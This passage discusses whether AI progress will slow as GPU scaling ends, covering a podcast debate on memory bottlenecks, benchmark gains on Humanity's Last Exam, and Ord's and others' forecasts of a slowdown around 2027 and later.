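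Dettmers and Fu debated whether GPU scaling is ending in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where Dettmers emphasised the time it takes to move data between memory and processor. Chips are often idle while waiting for data, so he and Fu may be describing the same problem. They disagree mainly about how much of this idle time engineers can eliminate.

The argument that models will keep improving is stronger when it doesn't rely on chips alone, because developers can also improve algorithms, produce new training data and use AI in their research. All of these would have to slow before models stopped improving. Recent results support this view. Hennessy's slides from January 2026 put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, below 40 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent using tools, according to Anthropic's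 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though the tools may explain part of the difference.

Ord takes a position between the two. In the discussion with West, Ord expected scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, and allowed that new methods might start further S-curves. Ord predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and a more noticeable slowdown from 2027, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute the forecast. A commenter on Nesov's essay thought that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress might not look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the chips they already have.
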